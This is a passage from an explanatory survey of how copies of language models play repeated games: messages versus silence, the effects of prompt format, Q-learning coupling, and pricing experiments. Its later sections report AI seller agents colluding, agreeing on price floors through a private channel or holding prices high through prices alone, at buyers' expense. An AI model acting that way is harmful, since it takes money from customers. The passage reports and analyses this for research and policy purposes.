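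Pairing different models would show how much simultaneous defection depends on shared weights. But different models could still defect together because they know which round is last, so pairing models that end the game differently would be more informative. For example, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 should defect together less often in round ten than two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would.

Researchers could stagger the histories by having one copy play five rounds with a third player before it meets its partner. If copies tend to test a partner after a certain number of total rounds, the two would now do so at different times. If they count only rounds with the current partner, they would still do so at the same time, and the researchers would need to give them different records of that partner's play instead. In either version, copies reacting to a common last round should still defect together.

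## Experiments on repeated play between identical agents

The "open" and "silent" games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues published in November 2026 allow a direct comparison of how copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without messages. The comparison is useful because Anthropic's agents could send messages.

### The same game with and without messages

All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, at a temperature of 0.6. Each had one of three personas, which its partner couldn't see. Neutral agents tried only to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents cared equally about both players' payoffs, and deceptive agents could mislead. The researchers ran 15 open and 15 silent games for each of the six possible pairings, or 180 games. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a 70% chance of another round. Agents with different personas had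 different prompts, so the cleanest comparison between copies comes from the 30 games in which both agents were neutral.

Pairs without a deceptive agent earned more when they could exchange messages. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate only slightly more often with messages (33% of the time) than without them (28%). Neutral agents became more forgiving with messages, returning to cooperation after a joint defection 22% of the time, compared with 9% without them.

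These rates help explain how silent games get stuck in mutual defection. If two neutral agents decide separately at the silent rate, at least one of them returns to cooperation 17% of the time, but both return in the same round less than 1% of the time. An agent that returns alone scores 0 and may well go back to defecting. At the open rate, at least one returns 39% of the time and both return together 5% of the time.

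The two games described earlier are consistent with this pattern. The silent pair ended in lasting joint defection, while the open pair defected together in rounds 16 and 17 and began cooperating again together in round 18.

Each message arrived only after the round's moves, so nothing either agent wrote in round 16 could have affected the other's move in that round, though a message from round 15 could have. The paper attributes the joint return in round 18 to messages. That is plausible, since two agents would rarely return together by chance, but the evidence is a single game that the researchers picked as an illustration.

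The paper doesn't attribute the joint defection to messages or quote any message proposing it. Random reversals, which affected 10% of moves, may have started it, but they are unlikely to explain it alone, because they would turn two rounds of intended cooperation into two joint defections only once in 10,000 times. So the game is some evidence that messages can help copies resume cooperation together, but little evidence about whether messages made Anthropic's agents defect together.

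Another game in the same study provides better evidence that messages can hurt a group by making its agents act alike. Four agents shared an apple orchard, and in each round every agent chose either to harvest apples or to clean up pollution. Apples stop growing if too few agents clean, but cleaning earns nothing, so the group does best when some agents clean and the others harvest. In groups of three neutral agents and one benevolent agent, messages lowered the group's total from 9.38 to 8.38 points per round. With three benevolent agents and one neutral agent, the total fell from 9.19 to 8.67. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute these losses to too many agents cleaning at once, which left apples unpicked.

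Messages were useful only when the sender was honest. A neutral agent's message reduced the uncertainty about its next move by 0.49 bits, while a deceptive agent's reduced it by 0.02 bits. The maximum possible reduction for a choice between two actions is 1 bit.

### Why silent copies stay stuck

A player that has seen only defection may conclude that its partner will never cooperate. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies how one reasoning model forms such beliefs. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 50 games against each of five scripted strategies and could see the last ten rounds. The researchers split its written reasoning into sentences and, after each one, asked the model what kind of opponent it was facing.

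The model ended almost half of its rounds against tit-for-tat with the wrong answer. As joint defections filled the record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and so it kept defecting. This mistake is partly unavoidable, because the two strategies leave identical records after ten joint defections, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate once and see what happens. But in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

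Two copies that play roughly like tit-for-tat could both make this mistake, each assuming the other will not cooperate when either would have responded to an offer. A message can show that the partner is willing to cooperate, which the record does not. The opponents in this experiment were scripts and the model was not Gemma, so this is only a likely explanation of the games without messages.

### Messages in other games

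Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) is often cited in this field. According to Tirapongprasert and colleagues' summary, the models did well in games that reward self-interest but struggled to coordinate when the players' payoffs differed. This suggests that messages would help most when the players mainly need to match each other's choices.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested this with a four-player Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, hunting the stag pays best if everyone joins in, while hunting a hare pays less but is safe. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the others to cooperate has no reason to defect. The players' main problem is being sure of one another, and a single word from each was enough to solve it:

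| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

The related models did much better without messages. They may have had similar defaults, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those defaults from other differences between the groups. Related models also aren't exact copies.

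In the study's public goods game, where players could also pay to punish one another, messages raised contributions but did not always raise payoffs. When the pot grew by 60%, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced their cooperation. When the pot quadrupled, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 458 to 480. Cooperation rates alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how well agents did.

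### Known and hidden endings

Gemma's agents couldn't know which round would be their last, but the models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) knew they were playing 20 rounds. Their partners were scripts, shown to the models as virtual faces with a reputation and changing expressions. One script was generous: it always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection.

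In the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expressions. Older models in the same study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, mostly treated the last round like the ones before it.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 that treated each other this way would both defect in round 20. Joint cooperation gave each player 5 points and joint defection gave each 3, so copies that had cooperated for 19 rounds would each finish with 98 points instead of 100. Running the experiment in self-play would show how far these results apply to copies.

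### How much depends on the wording

Self-play results can also change with the format of the agents' persona, even when the game stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had pairs of identical agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times per condition. The persona was always a strategic agent that wants to maximise its payoff, and only its format varied, from a paragraph of prose to a bulleted list or a table.

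The same group published a fuller analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). There, copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% of the time with the bulleted one, with which each copy scored 1.48 fewer points per round. The researchers also varied how they described the game (neutrally, in moral terms or in terms of risk) and how they presented the record of past rounds (as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics). The figures below are the largest differences in self-play cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points. Those marked "n.s." could be due to chance.

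| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

The persona's format had by far the largest effect on three of the models. DeepSeek hardly responded to any of the changes, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that formatting doesn't matter.

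Playing against a copy increased the effect of the format for most models. For example, GPT-5.2 with the bulleted persona defected about 27% of the time against a script that always cooperates, and 77% of the time in self-play. The 27% comes from payoffs in the May audit. Against the script, an agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The table persona earned 2.00 points per round more than the prose persona, which is possible only if the table persona always defected and the prose persona always cooperated. The bulleted persona earned 0.54 points per round more than the prose persona, so it defected in about 0.54/2 = 27% of rounds.

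Retaliation could account for most of the difference. If each copy had a 27% chance of defecting unprovoked in any round, and both defected for good once either had done so, they would both cooperate in the first round 53% of the time and in all of the first three rounds only 15% of the time. Over ten rounds, each would cooperate about 16% of the time. The actual agents cooperated 23% of the time, so they may have been a little more forgiving.

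The October analysis measured the same effect against four scripted opponents. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripts and by 75 points in self-play. The effect of the format was also larger in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points, but 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. Some increase is expected because the new format changes both players' behavior in self-play, while a script's rules stay the same.

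The design may be flawed because the software counted an answer as a defection if it still couldn't read it after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would look less cooperative. The two audits also come from the same group and use almost the same set-up, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

Still, these results are a reason for caution about single experiments with copies. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used one model and one prompt format, and another format might have changed how often their agents cooperated, with or without messages. The same is true of Anthropic's game, whose prompt isn't public.

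### Groups that resemble people only on average

The experiments so far involved two to four agents. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used hundreds and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. One network was a grid of 625 copies of a model, each with four neighbors. The other had 604 copies, each with 2 to 16 neighbors. In each round, an agent saw what its neighbors had done and earned in the previous round, then chose one action to play against all of them.

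Two cooperators got 7 each, a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0, and two defectors got 0 each. The game is slightly milder than the usual prisoner's dilemma because an agent whose neighbors all defect loses nothing by cooperating. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average rate was closest to people's, so that match is partly a result of the choice. Llama 4's cooperation also fell early and then leveled off, as people's did. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and, after the slash, the standard deviation between players. In the "reshuffled" versions, players got new neighbors every round.

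| Network | People | Copies of Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.07 |
| Uneven network | 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.09 |

The averages are fairly close, but in three of the four versions the copies differed from each other much less than people did. The researchers also calculated the spread that would result if every player tossed the same biased coin each round, with the bias set to the human average. On the reshuffled grid and the fixed uneven network, this spread was closer to the human one than Llama 4's was, but on the reshuffled uneven network Llama 4's was closer. Giving each agent on the grid a random temperature didn't noticeably increase the variation among them.

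On the fixed uneven network, copies varied almost as much as people did, probably because an agent with 2 lasting neighbors and one with 16 build up very different histories, and therefore different contexts. On the grid, every agent has the same number of neighbors and sees much the same thing.

The copies also followed different rules from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of their neighbors who had just cooperated, and it also depended on their own previous move. Llama 4's chance of cooperating often changed more steeply. On the grid, after it had defected, its response to cooperative neighbors ran in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with agents that chose at random made the group more like people in some respects, but the difference in rules remained.

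An average cooperation rate can't show whether agents change their behavior together. A group in which everyone cooperates 30% of the time has the same average as one in which 30% always cooperate and the rest never do. The first group is more likely to change all at once, since whatever changes one member's behavior will probably change the others' too. The spread between agents and the rules they follow are therefore more useful than the average for predicting simultaneous defection.

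### Learning algorithms that fall into step

Economists found joint swings between cooperation and defection in a much simpler kind of program. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. After playing an action and receiving a payoff *r*, it updates its estimate *Q* for that action:

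*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* + *γM* − *Q*)

*M* is the program's highest current estimate for any action. The learning rate *α* determines how far one result moves the estimate, and *γ* determines how much weight future payoffs get. The program usually plays the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability *ε* it picks an action at random to learn its result.

In the paper's game, each of two players has $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With *g* at 1.8, the payoffs are:

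| | Column invests | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Row invests | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| Row keeps | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Keeping the money is dominant, so one might expect two profit-maximising programs to learn to keep it. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, they did so only when *g* was low. For higher values, they went through cycles of cooperating together for a while, defecting together briefly and then cooperating again. A cycle works like this:

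1. While both cooperate, each program's estimate for cooperating stays high, because it reflects a cooperative partner.
2. Now and then, a program tries defecting at random and earns 3.8, which raises its estimate for defecting.
3. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, the program defects regularly. Its partner soon finds that defecting pays better too.
4. Both now earn 2 per round, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they update them almost every round.
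5. They hardly ever try cooperating, so those estimates still reflect the earlier period, when the partner cooperated.
6. Cooperating soon looks better to both, and they return to it at about the same time.

Each program misestimates what cooperating would earn against a partner that is currently defecting. Their estimates are wrong in the same way because their payoffs come from the same sequence of joint moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The programs exchange no messages, and they cannot retaliate because they keep no record of past moves.

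The researchers worked out when it can happen by treating the many small updates as a smooth process and assuming that both programs start with the same estimates. Lasting cooperation is possible only if the programs experiment rarely enough:

*ε* < 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

In the simulations, *ε* was 0.1, so *g* had to be above about 1.1. Even then, some starting estimates lead to constant defection. Coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance by working out what the action it didn't take would have earned.

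Copies of a language model can also switch between cooperation and defection together, but for a different reason. Their weights don't change during a game, and they respond to the history in their context. Deleting that history resets them, whereas a Q-learning program would keep its estimates. Copies are also alike before the first round, while Q-learning programs can start with different estimates and become linked only by playing each other. Unlike these programs, a language model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma, predict its partner's reaction or identify the last round.

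The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is a partial parallel, since most agents changed roads on the same day after the same bad trip. But Q-learning programs need many rounds to synchronize, while copies of a language model can do so after a single round or with no shared experience.

### Pricing as a prisoner's dilemma

Sellers of the same product often face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sellers pay $10 per item and can charge $12 or $11.50. There are 100 buyers, who all go to the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. The profits in dollars are:

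| | Column charges $12 | Column charges $11.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Row charges $12 | 100, 100 | 0, 150 |
| Row charges $11.50 | 150, 0 | 75, 75 |

Keeping the price high is cooperation, and undercutting is defection. Each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both charge $12 than if they both charge $11.50. When sellers can choose any price, economists call this a *Bertrand game*. In a single round, sellers with identical products and costs should set prices so low that they make almost no profit.

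In a repeated game, the threat of a price war can keep prices up, although this gets harder with more sellers. If *n* sellers share the market at $12 and all switch to $11.50 for good once anyone undercuts, nobody gains by undercutting as long as the chance of another round is at least

(3*n* − 4)/(3*n* − 3)

This is 67% for two sellers, 83% for three and 95% for eight, because each seller's share of the market shrinks as sellers are added, while the reward for taking the whole market stays the same.

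In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight sellers played a Bertrand game. Sellers with a private channel began colluding in round 1, when one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale cost was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niches. They agreed on price floors by round 3. Sellers without one matched prices through the public board.

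The agreement on price floors is clear evidence of collusion. The penny-exact matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs should also charge the same price when they compete hard. A matched price well above 10 would suggest collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report the price. Copies might also choose the same price by default, just as they choose the same branch name. Comparing their first prices, set before anything was posted on the board, would show how much of the matching came from the board.

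Being copies could make such sellers more likely to keep prices high. If a seller thinks there is a probability *b* that its copy will cut its price in the same round, it expects 150 − 75*b* from cutting its own price and 100 from keeping it high. Cutting stops being worthwhile when *b* reaches 2/3. Anthropic didn't report a version with different models, so there is no way to tell whether being alike influenced its agents.

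Sellers can collude without knowing that they are alike. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms. Each agent saw every price from past periods and the demand for its own product. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't suggest colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or disclose that the competitor was a computer or used the same technology. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they quickly and consistently reached prices well above the competitive level.

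The wording of the instructions also affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept their prices high. They reset a game to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own reasoning. Fear of a price war was therefore at least part of the cause of the high prices, not just an explanation the agent gave afterwards. The agents' behavior also fitted a pattern of reward and punishment, in which one seller answers a low price with several periods of low prices. This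 pattern is closer to ordinary collusion between firms than to spontaneous coupling, which needs no punishment.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market into niches, as Anthropic's agent proposed. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents running firms chose how much of several products to sell, and they tended to divide the products among themselves. This requires identical agents to make different choices, which they do badly when they choose only once and can't communicate. In a repeated game, they can use a small early difference in what each one sells to settle on different products.

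### When cooperation costs others

"Cooperation" in a prisoner's dilemma means only that the players do better together. The payoff table leaves out everyone else, including the buyers in a pricing game. When both sellers in the example raise their price from $11.50 to $12, their combined profit rises from $150 to $200. All of the extra $50 comes from the 100 buyers, who each pay 50 cents more. If some buyers don't buy at the higher price, buyers lose more than the sellers gain, because those who drop out lose the benefit of buying and no seller receives it.

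The same tendency can therefore be useful or harmful, depending on how it affects people outside the game. Agents trained to cooperate with their copies so that they share a server fairly may also keep prices high when rival shops use them. If those agents all defected instead, customers would pay lower prices.

Regulators have fewer ways to prevent this than to prevent an ordinary cartel. A ban on private channels between sellers' agents would not have affected Fish's agents, whose only contact was through prices, which shops have to show to customers. Requiring competitors to use different models may not be enough, because Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Instructions are also hard to screen for signs of collusion, since the wording that led to near-monopoly profits only told the agent to focus on long-term profit.
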